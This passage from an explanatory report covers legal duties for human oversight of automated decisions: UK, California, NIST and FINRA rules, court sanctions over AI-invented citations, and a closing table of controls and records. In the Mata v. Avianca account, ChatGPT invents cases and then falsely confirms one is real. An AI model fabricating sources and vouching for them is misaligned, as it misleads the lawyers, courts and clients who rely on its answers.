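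The UK has replaced its own version of Article 22 with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. UK employers have more freedom than EU ones to automate decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

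The hiring manager closely resembles the one in the ICO's example, who rejects a low-scoring candidate with a click. The time she took is more informative than her acceptance rate. If the log shows that she dealt with 40 applications in four minutes, she spent an average of six seconds on each, which is too little time to read an application.

California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test. Its rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment and lending. A person counts as involved only if they:

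- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
- analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to change the decision

The hiring manager may meet the first and third conditions, but she fails the second if she looks only at the ranking. Companies that are covered by the rules and already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will then have to notify applicants before using it, explain on request how it was used, and let people opt out. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for some hiring tools.

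A California employer that conducts a real review must still follow the state's employment discrimination regulations. These regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that only help a person decide, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. An employer that wants one procedure for all these places could have the manager read each application and write a short reason before looking at the ranking.

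### What supervisors recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) in July 2024. It is voluntary, though a contract can make it binding between the parties. One of the 12 risks it lists is "human-AI configuration", which covers automation bias, overreliance, unjustified aversion to AI and emotional attachment to it. Including aversion is sensible, since relying too little on AI also has drawbacks.

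NIST suggests that organisations write acceptable-use policies for chatbots and decision-making tasks, with criteria for questions that the software should refuse. It also suggests checking the sources and citations in the model's output before deployment and during use. These actions fit the grades of use described earlier, but NIST lets each organisation decide how much overreliance to tolerate.

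In finance, existing duties usually matter more than new rules about AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, stated in its 2026 oversight report that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Brokerages already have a binding duty to supervise their staff's work. FINRA created no new legal requirements in the report, but it suggested practices such as storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of the model staff used, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias.

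Suppose a brokerage manager always accepts a chatbot's ranking of which customer complaints are urgent. If a serious complaint waits three months at the bottom of the list, the firm must explain how it supervised the process, even though no FINRA rule sets a minimum number of overrides. Saved chats would show only what the chatbot recommended, so the firm could show that someone was checking the rankings by producing a sample of low-ranked complaints that had been reread.

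### What courts do about invented citations

The duty to verify is clearest in court, because a lawyer who signs a document vouches for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented. One had used ChatGPT for the research and asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The other had signed the brief without reading the cases.

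The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. The two lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the invented cases after their opponents and the court questioned them.

Many similar rulings followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 1,000 decisions worldwide in the first half of 2026. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. The total doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and a court discussed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI.

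In February 2026, a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for a brief with 21 invented quotations or serious misstatements. The court indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid and accepted responsibility. As in *Mata*, the lawyer's response to being caught affected the outcome, so a company that finds an invented source should correct it immediately.

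In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two cases involving false citations. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. It also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to make sure lawyers do so.

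The purchasing manager has no comparable duty to a court, but she can likewise open every source before signing. This works well for citations because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, and the hiring manager cannot look up whether the applicant ranked sixth would have been better than the one ranked fifth.

### Whether required oversight shifts blame to staff

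Critics argue that requiring a human reviewer mainly gives organisations someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this person a "moral crumple zone", because the employee absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. The policies can therefore make a faulty system look safe while shifting responsibility to the staff who operate it.

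The evidence in the previous section supports this argument's premise, since even people who were paid for right answers and given immediate feedback followed most of the wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides the duty to counter automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector cannot confirm that a hiring manager kept automation bias in mind while approving a long series of rankings, even if the manual mentions it.

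Defenders of required oversight can reply that Article 26 also puts duties on the employer, who must choose a competent reviewer and provide training, authority and support. If the employer gives the hiring manager 30 seconds per application, the employer is at fault, and the requirement helps her prove it. Removing the reviewer would also leave applicants with nobody to hear their objections. Under the GDPR, the UK rules and California's test, an employer gains nothing from a reviewer who has no real influence.

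The reply is more convincing about what the law requires than about what happens inside companies. A manager can discipline an employee the same day, even if no regulator ever examines the case. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes economics researcher Johannes Walter, who warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. An employer that thinks this way is likely to appoint a reviewer and add no other controls.

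Green proposes making organisations show that human oversight works before they rely on it. A seeded-error test can provide that evidence. If most trained reviewers miss the same planted error, the procedure is faulty, and the company can't fairly blame the next person who misses one. If nearly all of them catch it when they open the application, someone who signs without opening it has a weaker excuse. The company should keep the results, even when they are embarrassing, because they help distinguish its failures from the employee's.

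### Duties, controls and records

The controls in the table are reasonable ways to meet each duty, but as of December 2026, no court or regulator has confirmed that they are sufficient.

| Duty | Status | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Binding | Practice on closed cases that include wrong advice | Content, length and attendance; test results before and after |
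| Let overseers stay aware of automation bias (AI Act, Article 14) | Binding on providers from 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit | The employer obtains the provider's instructions and runs a seeded-error test | The instructions; the share of wrong advice accepted |
| Assign capable overseers with real authority (AI Act, Article 26) | Binding on deployers from the same date | A named signer with enough time and the power to stop the decision | Written authority, time allowed, overrides and reasons |
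| Inform workers and applicants (AI Act, Article 26) | Binding from the same date | A notice before the system is used | Dated copies of the notice |
| Avoid solely automated significant decisions, unless an exception applies (GDPR, Article 22) | Binding | The manager reads each application before she sees the ranking | Her reason for each decision, with the part of the application it relies on |
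| Involve a person meaningfully, or provide safeguards (UK) | Binding | The same review, and a way to contest the result | Reasons, time taken, challenges and their outcomes |
| Give notice, access and an opt-out when technology replaces human decisions (California) | Binding; existing users have until 1 January 2027 | A reviewer who meets all three conditions, or the notices and opt-out | Evidence of the review, or notices and responses to requests |
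| Manage human-AI configuration (NIST) | Voluntary | Rules for each type of decision; checks of sources | The current rules and the results of the checks |
| Supervise staff who use AI (FINRA) | Supervision is binding; the AI suggestions are not | Regular review of a sample of outputs | Prompts, outputs, model version and corrections |
| Verify citations filed in court | Binding on lawyers | The signer opens and reads every source | A copy of each source, marked with who read it and when |
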